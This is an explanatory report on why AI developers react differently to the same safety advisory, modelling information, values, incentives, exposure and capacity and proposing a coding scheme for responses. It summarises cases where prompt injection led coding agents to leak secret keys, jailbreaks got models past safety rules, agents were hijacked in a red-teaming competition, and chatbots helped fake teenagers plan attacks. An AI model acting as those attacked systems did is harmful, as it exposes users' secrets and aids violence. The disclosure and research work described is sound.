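# Why AI developers respond differently to the same safety warning: telling differences in information from differences in values

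## What a safety advisory is and what can make responses differ

AI developers regularly receive warnings that their systems could cause harm, and several often receive much the same warning within a few weeks of one another. One may add a safeguard, another may rewrite a page of documentation, and a third may never answer. Outsiders tend to explain such differences by saying either that the developers knew different things or that they cared to different degrees about the people at risk. Regulators, researchers and customers have reason to find out which explanation is right, and they mostly have to do so from outside the companies.

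A case from 2025 and 2026 shows the puzzle on a small scale. Over several months the security researcher Aonan Guan told Anthropic, Google and GitHub (a Microsoft subsidiary) that outsiders could trick their AI coding agents into giving away secret access keys. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet*, Anthropic confirmed the flaw, raised its severity score from 9.3 to 9.4, paid Guan $100 and updated its documentation. GitHub called the finding a known issue that it could not reproduce, and later paid $500. Google paid an undisclosed sum. None of the three published a notice that would have alerted users of older versions. Given the score, Anthropic plainly did not think the flaw trivial, so its choice of a documentation change needs some other explanation. GitHub's first reply could mean that its staff honestly failed to make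 the attack work, or that they did not try very hard. (The three flaws were also similar rather than identical, which leaves room for yet another explanation.)

### Forms of advisory

A safety advisory is a specific warning that an AI system has a hazard or flaw, sent to or published for people who can act on it. Security teams often reserve the word "advisory" for the notice a company issues to its own users. In this report, a public notice of that kind is one possible response to a safety advisory. The developer that receives the advisory may train a model, modify one, or only ship a product built on one.

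*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses "flaw" as the broadest term, for any conditions or behaviours that allow a breach of a policy on safety, security or other unwanted effects. A hazard is a set of conditions that may lead to an incident, and an incident is an event that has already done harm or broken a policy. Many advisories concern hazards, so the developer has to judge a harm that has not happened. This leaves more room for honest disagreement than an accident report would.

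Guan's messages were private reports. In a private report, the person who finds a flaw writes to the developer, usually with steps for reproducing it, and doesn't have to tell anyone else. Sometimes a coordinator passes the report on. One coordinator is the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, which has sent reports of software flaws to the companies concerned since 1988. CERT/CC's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) describes a case in which the center told seven AI developers about two jailbreaks, which are ways of wording requests so that a model stops following its safety rules.

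A published research finding is available to everyone at once, but nobody can be sure the right person at each company reads it. Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* describes a test in which researchers from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, working with CNN, posed as 13-year-old boys planning shootings and bombings. Eight of the ten chatbots they tried would help them.

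A safety advisory can be a letter from public officials. WSOC-TV's *Prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence* reports that 21 prosecutors urged OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and other companies in 2026 to adopt five safeguards, including a crisis mode that users cannot talk their way out of. Separately, 35 state attorneys general wrote to xAI about sexual images that its chatbot Grok had made of people without their consent. Most of those states had announced no formal investigation, and Mondaq's *35 State AGs Don't Grok XAI, Issue Letter Of Concern* describes the letter as a way to draw attention to the issue. A developer may learn little from such a letter, but the letter makes the problem harder to ignore, so a developer that acts afterwards may be responding to new information or only to pressure.

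Government testing bodies also send notices. In 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute evaluated systems from OpenAI and Anthropic, and both companies then improved their security, according to NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025). CyberScoop reported that the testers found two new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's systems, which a skilled attacker could have used to get past protections and control computers remotely. Such a warning is likely to reach the developer, because the testers and the developer already work together (OpenAI had partnered with CAISI for more than a year). But developers that choose to let testers in may differ from other developers in more than the information they receive.

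### From receipt to public notice

A company handles a warning in roughly seven steps: receipt, triage (sorting by kind and urgency), reproduction, risk assessment, a decision, a fix and a public notice. The warning can stall at any of them. One report about Cursor, an AI code editor, stalled at several, and both sides have published their accounts.

Mindgard's *Cursor 0day* (2026) describes a flaw that the firm, which tests the security of AI products, found on 15 December 2025. Cursor on Windows would automatically run a malicious program if it had a certain name and sat in a project folder the user opened. Mindgard wrote to Cursor's security address the same day and got no reply. A month later, after Mindgard had asked for a contact on LinkedIn, Cursor's head of security said an automated step had failed to invite the firm to file its report through HackerOne, a platform where companies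 pay outsiders for finding flaws. If that is right, the first month of silence was due to a technical failure, but an outsider could not have known whether the cause was that or indifference.

Mindgard filed again on 15 January. The next day, the report was rejected as out of scope, Mindgard objected, and the report was reopened once HackerOne had reproduced the flaw. Scope rules stop many AI reports at triage. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) classes 39% of vendors as restrictive, meaning that they dismiss AI-related reports or offer no way to send them. A developer may also be unable to reproduce a flaw because the report lacks details. Longpre and colleagues point out that a developer needs to know the model, the version, the means of access and the location, but most reporting forms have no standard field for anything beyond the model's name.

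HackerOne confirmed on 20 January that Cursor had the report, but Mindgard and Cursor still disagreed about how serious the flaw was. Mindgard called the impact critical. In *Addressing the recent Mindgard report* (2026), Cursor called the practical risk limited because the attack works only on Windows and only when a user opens a folder that already contains the malicious file. It added that customers decide which folders to open in the editor and can turn on a restricted mode for those they do not trust.

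After assessing a risk, a company decides whether the likely harm justifies the effort of acting. Mindgard asked Cursor for news in February, March and April and got none. Cursor may have decided against a fix, not decided anything, or had a fix waiting in a queue, and outsiders can't tell which. Mindgard's *Does This Sound Like an Acceptable Zero Day Response?* argues that scope determines who gets a reward and that customer security is a separate engineering question, so the ruling on scope doesn't show what Cursor decided about a fix.

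On 1 June Mindgard told HackerOne that it planned to publish, and it did so on 14 July. In *Request for official public advisory or changelog entry*, a thread on Cursor's forum, a customer cited press reports that Cursor had dealt with the issue on 13 July, the day before. The timing suggests that the coming publicity mattered, though a slow queue could have led to the same date by chance. The customer complained that Cursor had issued no notice or CVE (an entry in the public catalogue of software flaws) linking the fix to a version. Cursor called this fair feedback and in August told users which version to install.

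Fixes differ in kind as well as in speed. In 2025, the researcher Ari Marzouk disclosed more than 30 flaws in AI coding tools and told The Hacker News (2025) that some of the attacks had worked on every tool tested. BeyondMachines reported that major vendors issued patches and notices, while Anthropic changed Claude Code's documentation and added warnings.

### Five sources of a difference

Mindgard guessed at the reasons for Cursor's silence: bounty programmes may have too many reports to handle, the company may have been busy with its acquisition by SpaceX, or it may not have been concerned about users when billions of dollars were at stake. These explanations differ in kind, and it helps to sort them under five headings, which cover most cases.

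*Information* is what a developer has received, understood and come to believe about the hazard, including what it believed before the warning. Developers can receive the same report and still believe different things. After receiving the report on the two jailbreaks, DeepSeek told CERT/CC that the model had hallucinated the internal settings it appeared to leak, so this was an ordinary jailbreak rather than a deeper fault. Another developer could have read the same report and concluded that the settings were real and the fault was deeper.

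*Values* are the weight a developer gives to preventing harm to others, relative to its other aims. Two developers may agree that a flaw has a one in a hundred chance of hurting someone and still differ on whether to delay a launch over it.

*Incentives* are outside rewards and penalties, such as revenue, liability and reputation, that change what a response is worth to the developer. They are easy to confuse with values, because a company that fears a lawsuit can behave much like a company that cares. A comparison within one company helps here. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, describe two reporting channels at Anthropic. For jailbreaks that bear on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, a researcher must win acceptance to a programme and sign a non-disclosure agreement. For cyberattack jailbreaks that target the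 model Claude Fable 5, anyone may submit a report without such an agreement, and may publish once the timing is settled with Anthropic. The cyber channel opened after the US government had reportedly suspended access to that model over its cyber capabilities, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave put the difference down to this pressure. Anthropic's values presumably did not change from one hazard to the other. (Its view of the hazards might have, though. A leaked weapon recipe is arguably harder to undo than a leaked software exploit, which would be a reason for secrecy too.)

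*Exposure* is how far the hazard applies to a developer's products and users. It is often a matter of degree. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a competition in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack AI agents running on 13 leading models. At least one attack succeeded against every model, but the number of successful attacks differed sharply. Attacks that worked on the more secure models were also likely to work on the less secure ones, but not the reverse. The same warning can therefore be urgent for one developer and minor for another. After the test with the fictitious 13-year-olds, Anthropic had less to fix than most developers because Claude had refused to help more than half the time.

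*Capacity* is the staff, skill, time and tools that a developer has for handling a warning. In April 2026 Jeremy Stanley, who works on open-source software, wrote of a "seemingly unending deluge" of reports from researchers who use language models to look for flaws (quoted in a reply by Greg (2026) on an Openwall mailing list). A team receiving that many reports can know about a flaw and care about it, but still not reach it for months.

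### Why the diagnosis matters

The right remedy depends on the cause: more evidence, or a better way of sending it, helps a developer that did not know, while liability and regulation are meant for one that knew and chose otherwise. Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI alleges the second cause, claiming that the company knowingly marketed ChatGPT to children without adequately addressing safety concerns, according to ConsumerAffairs' *States are probing OpenAI’s impact on children and vulnerable users*. New York's attorney general has separately subpoenaed OpenAI for documents, including some on internal policies. A subpoena is one of the few ways an outsider can learn what a company knew.

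A developer that is short of staff needs a different remedy, because further reports would only lengthen its queue. Penalties can also backfire. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that fear of lawsuits can deter developers from documenting risks, because the record might later help a plaintiff prove negligence. A regulator that penalizes developers because it mistakes their ignorance for indifference could lead them to document less and know less about the risks.

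Finding the cause is a problem of identification, which requires enough data and assumptions to rule out every explanation but one. Suppose a landlord slips a note under two tenants' doors saying that the water will be off tomorrow. One tenant fills the bath and the other does nothing. The second tenant may not have seen the note, may not have believed it, may not mind a day without water, or may have a tank in the attic. Watching the taps for longer won't show which explanation is right. If the landlord instead delivers the message in person and the tenant repeats it back, the landlord can rule out that the tenant never received it, and checking the attic can rule out a tank. That leaves disbelief and not minding. To choose between them, the landlord needs either more data or an assumption, such as that anyone who repeats a message also believes it.

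### How findings reach developers

AI developers may not all receive a warning, or may receive it at different times. Longpre and colleagues found that a developer that receives a report does not pass it on by default, so a researcher whose discovery affects many models has to write to each company separately. Many of the researchers they spoke to did not know which reporting channels existed. A coordinator takes over some of that work but may not notify every developer at once. CERT/CC notified five developers of the two jailbreaks on 6 March 2025, Meta on 18 March and X, which offers Grok, on 8 April. It published on 25 April, so the first five had 50 days' warning and X had 17.

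Jailbreaks have even fewer reporting routes. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers with a concrete route for reporting them in August 2026. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) excluded jailbreaks from any vulnerability programmes they had. Google relied on feedback buttons inside its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried these and found no suitable place to describe a method of attack rather than a single bad answer, and no guarantee that anyone would act. xAI offered an email address. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper used it to report a jailbreak that worked across many kinds of harmful request, including redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. This is a single report from a researcher who argues for a different system, and it does not show whether anyone at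 xAI read the message.

Even a working reporting channel can keep a finding from reaching other developers. The weapons-related bounty programmes at OpenAI and Anthropic bind participants to secrecy, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave consider it legally unclear whether a participant may tell a second developer about a jailbreak that also works on its models. One developer may then fix a flaw that its rival doesn't know about, and their responses would differ because of information rather than values. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has brokered an agreement that lets members including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind share such findings, but how much they use it is not public.

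Developers cause some of this unevenness themselves. Each company decides whether to open a reporting channel, what to exclude from it and how many people read the inbox. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that fear of liability shapes those decisions, since a company that never acknowledges a report leaves less of a record that it knew. Where they are right, a developer's lack of information is partly a result of its incentives, and even a developer that can prove it did not know about a hazard may have preferred not to know.

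## Why a response alone cannot reveal its cause

Suppose that three developers receive the same safety advisory and none of them acts. A simple decision rule shows how they could arrive at the same silence for different reasons. A developer acts when

p × L × w ≥ C

where p is the probability it gives to the harm, L is the size of the harm, w is the weight it gives to harm suffered by others, and C is the cost of acting (engineering time, a late launch, lost sales). L and C are in the same unit, say millions of dollars. A weight of 1 means that the developer counts a dollar of harm to a stranger like a dollar of its own, and a weight of 0.25 means that it counts that dollar as 25 cents. The rule assumes that acting removes the harm completely. Real fixes seldom do, but a partial fix only makes L smaller.

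Let the harm be 100 and the cost 2.5 for all three developers.

| Developer | p | w | p × L × w | Action threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1 | 1.0 | 2.5% |
| 2 | 4% | 0.25 | 1.0 | 10% |
| 3 | 50% | 0.02 | 1.0 | 125% |

Each developer values acting at 1.0, less than the cost of 2.5, so each does nothing. Developer 1 cares about strangers as much as about itself but thinks the harm very unlikely. Developer 3 thinks the harm as likely as not but gives it very little weight. Developer 2 is in between. The last column gives the action threshold, which is the probability of harm above which the developer would act. It equals C divided by L × w. Developer 3's threshold is above 100%, so no evidence about the hazard could make it act while its weight and costs stay the same.

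An outsider sees how each developer responds but not the values of p and w in this table. When a developer does nothing, an outsider can infer only that the product of the three terms is below 2.5, which is true for many different pairs of p and w. A fix is also ambiguous. If acting cost 0.5 instead of 2.5, all three developers would ship the fix, and Developer 3 would look as conscientious as Developer 1. Even when responses differ, an outsider can't use them to rank developers by how much they care. A fourth developer with p = 10% and w = 0.5 reaches 5.0 and acts, while Developer 1, which gives the harm twice the weight, does nothing.

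Exposure, capacity and incentives fit into the same rule. Lower exposure makes L smaller, since a hazard does less damage through a product with few affected users. A shortage of capacity raises C, because a team with no spare engineers has to drop something else. Incentives can enter in two ways. A fine for ignoring an advisory, due whether or not anyone gets hurt, works like a cut in the cost of acting, and a fine of 1.5 would move all three developers at once. Liability for harm works differently, because the developer pays only if the harm happens. If F is the amount it would pay, the rule becomes

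p × (L × w + F) ≥ C

Developer 3 now acts once F reaches 3, while Developer 2 needs 37.5 and Developer 1 needs 150. Developer 3 cares least but responds to the smallest liability because it expects to have to pay.

### Why watching more choices may not help

Liability of this kind amounts to a bet on the harm. Economists have long inferred people's beliefs from their bets, so an outsider might try to infer the probability a developer assigns to the harm from the amount of liability that makes it act. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage showed that a person whose choices among bets obey certain rules of consistency behaves as if maximising expected utility, which means weighting the value of each outcome by its probability. But those choices identify a single set of probabilities only if a given prize is worth the same to the person however the world turns out.

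Tsakas (2022), in *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities*, illustrates the problem with an example adapted from letters between Savage and the economist Robert Aumann. A man is paralysed, and his wife would pay at most $10,000 for insurance that pays $100,000 if he does not recover. An observer who assumes that money is worth the same to her either way will conclude that she gives him a 90% chance of recovery. But she may value money more if he recovers and they can spend it together. If a dollar is worth three times as much to her in that case, the same $10,000 implies a 75% chance of recovery. If a dollar is worth 81 times as much, the figure Tsakas uses, the $10,000 implies a 10% chance.

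Even a complete record of how someone would choose among all possible bets would fit many different beliefs about how likely each state of the world is. We can replace one set of probabilities with any other, as long as neither contains a zero, and multiply the value of every outcome in each state by the old probability of that state divided by the new one. Probability times value is then the same as before in every state, so the person makes the same choices.

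If a catastrophe would bankrupt an AI developer, the developer could not pay a large penalty afterwards, so it may discount the penalty along with the harm. If Developer 3 counts each dollar of liability as two cents, it acts only when F reaches 150, just as Developer 1 does. An outsider who overlooked bankruptcy would conclude that both developers gave the harm a probability of 1%.

Savage admitted to Aumann that the problem was serious, but was "willing to live with it until something better comes along". Several people have tried to solve it. From 1961 the economist Jacques Drèze studied choices in which people can influence the outcome they are betting on, as developers can. This approach works only while the outcome is still open. Schmeidler, Karni and Vind (1983), in *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities*, derived probabilities and utilities together by also using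 the choices a person would make if the probabilities were different. *On the determination of subjective probability by choices* (2000) pointed out that the answer then depends on which hypothetical probabilities the analyst picks. The same paper develops another system, first designed by Karni and Schmeidler, that gives a unique answer. Like most of these proposals, it needs more than a record of ordinary choices.

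Every way of splitting probability from utility predicts the same choices, so some theorists argue that the split doesn't matter. A regulator can indeed ignore it if they only want to know whether a developer will act the next time the same sort of choice comes up. But the split matters to a regulator who plans to send new evidence, because evidence changes the probability and not the weight. It also matters to anyone who treats a developer's inaction as expert opinion that a hazard is small, because Developer 3's inaction doesn't reflect that opinion.

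### Asking for probabilities

*Measuring Expectations* (Manski, 2004) urged economists to ask people what they expect, in probabilities, rather than infer it from their choices. One of its examples is the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Proposers often offer half, which experimenters had taken as a sign that people like fairness. Manski worked out the best offer from a $60 total for six types of proposer. Each type is either selfish or cares equally about both players, and holds one of three beliefs about which offers the other player will accept. One type offers $15, another offers $40, and the other four offer $30. Two of those four are selfish and offer half because they expect the other player to reject a smaller offer.

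Researchers had usually avoided the problem by assuming that people's beliefs are correct. Manski finds this implausible because a student who wonders what a degree will earn faces the same difficulties as the labour economists who study the question, and those economists still disagree. If students ignore their own ability when they estimate what more schooling would earn them, a researcher who assumes they take it into account may wrongly conclude from their choices that they don't care about earnings. An outsider can make the same mistake by assuming that every developer drew the same conclusion from an advisory as an expert would.

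Knowing the probability helps a good deal, though it does not reveal the exact weight. If Developer 3 truthfully reports 50%, its inaction implies a weight below 0.05, since 50% × 100 × 0.05 is 2.5, and a weight that low is hard to excuse. If Developer 1 reports 1%, its inaction implies only a weight below 2.5, which is compatible with full concern for others. Manski suggests asking for a range when people can't honestly give one number. If a developer answers "between 1% and 10%", the upper limit on its weight is between 0.25 and 2.5, so a vague answer may reveal very little about the weight.

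A developer has a stake in its answer, since an admission that the chance of harm is 50% could turn up in a lawsuit. Paying people for accuracy, as experimenters often do, does not remove the stake. Tsakas considers a standard scheme that pays a fixed fee minus a penalty based on the squared error. Under this scheme, a wife who believes her husband has a 10% chance of recovering would report 90%, because the money is worth much more to her if he recovers.

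Tsakas (2025), in *Belief identification by proxy*, proposes asking about something in which the person has no stake. Suppose the husband enters a drug trial with a 50% chance of getting the real drug. The wife says that there is an 80% chance he got the drug if he recovers, and a 40% chance if he stays paralysed. These answers average out to the known 50% only if she gives recovery a 25% chance overall (a quarter of 80% plus three quarters of 40%). She therefore sees a 5% chance that he gets the placebo and recovers (20% of 25%). Since half the patients get the placebo, that means a 10% chance of recovery if he is given it. The placebo has no effect, so 10% is also the chance of recovery she gave him before the trial. Once she knows whether he has recovered, she has no reason to care which pill he took, and so no reason to distort her two answers.

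An interviewer could try something similar with a developer's staff, using the reliability of an outside test report in place of the drug. The method rests on assumptions that nobody can check from choices alone, above all that the staff have no stake in the substitute question. A company with cautious lawyers may also be as likely to refuse the substitute question as the direct one.

### Mistakes that look like bad values

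Research on discrimination faces the same problem. When an employer treats two groups differently, economists want to know whether the employer dislikes one group or is acting on beliefs about each group's productivity. A common test compares the treatment with the groups' actual performance and attributes any difference that performance does not explain to prejudice. In *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination*, Bohren, Haggag and colleagues (2019) argue that this test works only if employers' beliefs are accurate. They reviewed 105 papers on discrimination published in ten economics journals between 1990 and 2018. Nearly half tested whether preferences or beliefs were the source, but only seven tested whether the beliefs were wrong.

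In their own experiment, participants acting as employers stated the highest wage they would pay each of 20 workers, who had earlier answered a set of questions. Each worker's profile gave nationality, gender and age, among other details, but no score. The employers offered less to Americans than to Indians. Americans had in fact scored slightly higher (the difference was not statistically significant), so the usual test would have found prejudice against Americans. But when the researchers asked what scores they expected, the employers predicted that Americans would do much worse, and this mistake explained most of the gap in offers. After learning the true averages, the employers set wages for ten more workers and changed their offers in the direction that corrected their mistakes.

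The test can also go wrong the other way. Women received lower offers than men, but the gap in offers was smaller than the gap in scores, so the usual test would have indicated prejudice against men. In fact, the employers had underestimated the gap in scores.

Bohren and colleagues draw "isodiscrimination curves", each of which joins all the combinations of preferences and beliefs that lead to the same treatment. Developers 1, 2 and 3 lie on a curve of this kind, where p × w is always 0.01. An outsider who judges developers against the best available estimate of a risk is in effect applying the usual test. If experts put the probability of harm at 10%, any developer with a weight of 0.25 or more would have acted, so the outsider concludes that all three have weights below 0.25. That is wrong about Developer 1, which gives the harm its full weight but underestimates its probability. It is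 also too generous to Developer 3, because a developer that cared ten times as much would get the same verdict.

### When values shape beliefs

The employers in the experiment had little reason to keep believing their mistakes, but a company whose next product depends on a hazard being small has plenty of reason to keep underestimating it. This threatens the distinction between information and values. If people at the company believe what suits them, its low estimate of the risk is a result of its priorities, and calling the problem one of information understates the company's responsibility.

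Bénabou and Tirole (2016), in *Mindful Economics*, present evidence that people hold some beliefs partly because they value them, and trade accuracy against comfort or usefulness. People may avoid finding out the truth. For example, many people at risk of Huntington's disease or HIV refuse a test that is free, accurate and anonymous. People may also receive bad news and fail to take it in. Intelligence is not much protection, since people who are good at analysis are often better at explaining away evidence on subjects they feel strongly about.

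The experiment closest to the case of a shared advisory is a 1995 study by Babcock and colleagues, described by Bénabou and Tirole. Pairs of participants read the same file from a lawsuit over a traffic accident, with one acting for the plaintiff and the other for the defendant. Each could earn money by correctly predicting the judge's ruling. Participants' predictions differed widely when they learned their roles before reading the file, but far less when they learned them afterwards.

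Denial can also spread through an organisation. If colleagues who ignore a danger make the eventual disaster worse, everyone who would suffer from it finds the truth harder to face. Bénabou and Tirole say leaders' misperceptions tend to spread to the people below them. They expect denial to spread mostly in groups whose members share a fate and have few ways out, and where the disaster is rare but severe. Some AI developers may fit that description. But Bénabou and Tirole's examples, which include NASA's shuttle programme, Enron and the investment banks before 2008, come from investigations after a disaster, so they don't show how often such organisations fall into denial.

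Indifference can lead to ignorance even when nobody deceives themselves. Suppose a test could show for certain whether the harm will occur. Developer 1 would act on a bad result and prevent a harm of 100 at a cost of 2.5, so with a 1% chance of a bad result the test is worth 0.975 to it. Developer 3 counts the harm as only 2, so it would do nothing even if the result were bad, and the test is worth nothing to it. If the test costs 0.5, Developer 1 runs it and Developer 3 doesn't. An outsider who later finds that Developer 3 had no test results might attribute its inaction to a lack of information, even though it lacked the information because it cared too little about the harm to run the test.

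Despite this objection, information and values can still be separated at a given moment. When a developer decides, it has some estimate of the risk and gives the harm some weight, whatever shaped them. Suppose that Developer 1's estimate is 1% only because its managers dismissed a report that should have raised it to 4%. Its inaction still depends on that estimate. At 4% it would have reached 4.0 and acted, so persuading the managers to take the report seriously would change the outcome. The same effort would not change Developer 3's decision. Why the managers dismissed the report is a separate question that matters for assigning blame and preventing the next case.

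That reply seems right, but it can be hard to apply because people within a company may disagree about a risk. The security team may put it at 50% while the executive who decides puts it at 1%. The rule depends on the executive's estimate, since that is the one used in the decision, but outsiders may only ever see the security team's.

Timing can help tell a motivated belief from an ordinary mistake, as in the lawsuit experiment. An estimate that a developer made before it had money at stake is a useful benchmark for a later one. Bohren and colleagues suggest another test, which is to give people credible information and watch whether their behaviour changes. It should change if they were merely mistaken, but probably won't if the mistake hides a dislike. This test is less conclusive for developers, since a company may also carry on as before because it distrusts the source.

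Salonia (2025), in *Identifying Belief-dependent Preferences*, agrees with the critics that earlier theories of motivated belief, including that of Bénabou and Tirole, gave no way to separate tastes from beliefs using observable data. He proves that, under certain assumptions, choices about whether to receive information and which options to keep open afterwards can be used to separate them. Suppose a donor can find out how much of a gift will reach the recipient. If she asks for the information and commits in advance to a donation for each possible answer, she wants to know but doesn't trust herself to read the answer honestly. A developer that commits before a test to which result would delay a launch may be making a similar choice, though it may also just want to reassure regulators. The proof concerns one idealised person with a rich set of options, and outsiders rarely see a company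 make more than a few such choices.

### What each explanation predicts

Since a single response cannot reveal its cause, the next best option is to observe how developers respond when only one term of the rule changes. A fall in the cost of acting is the least useful change for separating information from values, because all three developers start to act when the cost reaches 1.0. New evidence and new liability are more useful, because evidence moves a developer that thought the harm unlikely, while liability moves one that thought it likely and did not care. The table assumes a developer that has so far done nothing, notices the change and could pay any penalty.

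| Why the developer did nothing | Strong evidence that the hazard is real | Acting becomes cheaper | Liability for harm rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| It thinks the harm unlikely (information) | Acts once its estimate passes its threshold | Acts if the cost falls far enough | Reacts little, because it does not expect to pay |
| It prefers to think the harm unlikely (motivated belief) | Reacts less than the evidence warrants, and may dispute or avoid it | Acts, and may find the hazard easier to admit | Could go either way: denial becomes more costly, but so does the truth |
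| It gives the harm little weight (values) | Reacts little, or not at all if its threshold is above 100% | Acts if the cost falls far enough | Acts at a fairly low level of liability |
| Acting costs too much for what it gains (cost and incentives) | Acts only if the expected harm now exceeds the high cost | Acts if the cost was the only obstacle | Acts if it thinks the harm reasonably likely |
| The hazard hardly affects its products (exposure) | Does nothing, unless the evidence concerns its own products | Acts only if the fix is nearly free | Reacts little, because it would cause little of the harm |
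| It lacks staff or time (capacity) | Moves the problem up its queue but may still be slow | Acts if the saving is in staff time | Acts late, after hiring or dropping other work |

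## Recording who was warned and what each developer did

Testing these predictions requires knowing which developers received a warning, when they received it and what they did next. Outsiders usually have to piece this together from company pages, press reports and court papers. The most common error in such records is a bias towards developers that publish a lot, which makes them look more responsible than those that publish little.

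### One row per developer and warning

The simplest record is a table with one row for each pair of developer and warning. If seven developers receive the same warning, the table gains seven rows. If a warning contains several requests, each request needs its own sub-row, because a developer may act on some and ignore the rest.

Every row needs four dates: when the sender sent the warning, when the developer received it, when it became public, and when the developer responded. Time to response should be counted from receipt. The Cursor case shows how much the starting date matters. If Cursor dealt with the flaw on 13 July 2026, it did so 210 days after Mindgard's first email, 174 days after HackerOne confirmed that Cursor had the report, and one day before the warning became public.

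Recording a warning as received requires proof, such as a reply, a ticket number or a public statement. For example, after 44 attorneys general wrote to chatbot companies in August 2025, a Replika spokesperson told 404 Media that the company had received the letter. A published finding usually has no known date of receipt, as with the virology warning discussed later, so the coder enters the publication date and marks receipt as unknown.

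Some developers will not have responded when the record closes, and leaving them out makes the group look faster than it is. Suppose two developers respond after 10 and 20 days and a third still hasn't after 200. The average of the known times is only 15 days. The third developer's entry should read "more than 200 days". Medical researchers have the same problem with patients still alive when a study ends, and their statistical methods can handle such entries.

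Two more columns help show whether the warning prompted an action. One lists the safeguards the developer already had before the warning, which could otherwise be mistaken for a response. The other lists events around the same time that might have prompted the same action, such as a lawsuit or a product launch.

### A response scale fixed in advance

The coders should write down the response scale before they look at any responses. Otherwise a coder who thinks well of a developer may count a friendly statement as action, and one who doesn't may dismiss a real fix as cosmetic. A workable scale has six steps and one separate code.

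| Code | Response | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| N | No public evidence | A search of a fixed list of places turns up nothing either way |
| 0 | No action | The developer refuses to act, or a new test shows that nothing has changed |
| 1 | Acknowledgement | The developer confirms receipt or promises to look into the warning |
| 2 | Documentation change | A dated change to a policy, manual or warning text |
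| 3 | Partial fix | A product change that lowers the risk for some users or some attacks |
| 4 | Full fix | The original attack or failure no longer works in a new test |
| 5 | Release withheld or withdrawn | The developer delays, restricts or recalls the product because of the hazard |

The steps rank responses by how much they reduce the hazard, not by how much the developer cares. Payments to the researcher and notices to users belong in separate columns, because a developer can pay for a report and fix the flaw without telling users.

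The difference between N and 0 matters most. Suppose two developers each fix 8 of the 10 flaws that people report to them, but one announces every fix and the other announces a quarter of them. The record then shows eight fixes for the open developer and two for the quiet one. A coder who enters 0 for every silence will conclude that the open developer acts four times as often. A coder who enters N instead will conclude that the open developer fixed between 80% and 100% of the flaws, and the quiet one between 20% and 100%. These ranges overlap, so the record doesn't show that either developer acts more often.

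Two people should code every row from the same saved evidence, without seeing each other's codes. The usual measure of their agreement is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The agreement score equals 1 when the coders always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as chance would produce. A low score usually means that the definitions are vague, and the coders should then rewrite them and start again. Removing the developer's name where the text allows it also helps, though this often won't work with a handful of famous companies.

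### What vendors say they will accept

A private report can only have an effect if the developer receives it, so the record should note which reporting channel each developer had at the time. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, collected this information for 264 AI vendors (companies that build products with substantial AI capabilities). They drew the names from nine AI product lists kept by the market research firm Gartner and merged duplicates. Many companies call themselves AI companies for marketing, but Gartner has a commercial reason to keep its lists accurate. The sample includes the largest developers but may not represent small firms that build on other companies' models.

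For each vendor, Piao and colleagues looked for a standard contact file on its website, searched the main bug bounty platforms and the web, and then checked the vendor's own pages. They found no channel for reporting flaws for 96 vendors (36%). Another 40% paid for valid reports, 16% had a reporting policy but paid nothing, and 21 vendors offered little more than an address. The researchers acknowledge that they may have missed some channels, but expect that someone with a flaw to report would have had the same difficulty finding them. Their search is therefore good enough for judging whether a warning would have arrived.

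Only 48 vendors (18%) mentioned AI flaws in their policies. Piao and colleagues divided the relevant text into 422 passages, and two of them separately coded a random 100. Their agreement was high (kappa = 0.816), so one author coded the rest alone. This is a sensible way to save work on hundreds of passages, although nobody would notice if the remaining coder began applying the codes differently. A record with a few dozen rows is small enough for two people to code all of it.

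Vendors mostly accept reports of flaws that look like ordinary security problems. All nine policies that mention unauthorised access to data accept reports of it, and nine of ten accept reports of model extraction, in which an outsider copies a model by querying it. Ten policies accept prompt injection, where planted text hijacks a model, and four exclude it. Ten accept harmful or insecure output, while twelve exclude it. Three accept jailbreaks and eight exclude them, and only one accepts hallucinations, while six exclude them. A researcher who reports a jailbreak and a data leak to the same company may therefore get opposite answers without anyone there having considered the particular case.

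The table should also have a column for the reasons vendors give for an exclusion. Eight pointed to a lack of demonstrable impact, seven said the behaviour was expected, five cited trouble reproducing such flaws, four called the risk low and two said that no patch was possible. Google's policy gives two reasons for excluding jailbreaks: they affect only the user's own session, and preventing them completely may be infeasible. In the decision rule, "low risk" is a claim about the probability or size of the harm, and "no patch" is a claim about the difficulty of acting. No vendor wrote that it gives the harm little weight, and none is likely to, so stated reasons can't show how often values are the cause.

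Piao and colleagues sort the vendors into three profiles:

- **Proactive** (46 vendors, 17%). These vendors explain how to report AI flaws. Nine of them, including Google, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic, actively invite such reports. Another 29, including Apple and Amazon, add AI to their existing lists, and eight, including OpenAI and GitHub, direct AI issues to a separate channel that pays nothing.
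- **Silent** (115 vendors, 44%). Their policies don't address AI flaws.
- **Restrictive** (103 vendors, 39%). Seven of them refuse AI reports, and the other 96 are the vendors for which the search found no channel.

The restrictive profile combines refusals with missing channels, but a record of responses should list them separately. The silent profile also doesn't show how developers behave. It includes Cursor, which had patched AI flaws, including one that let planted text run code through its agent.

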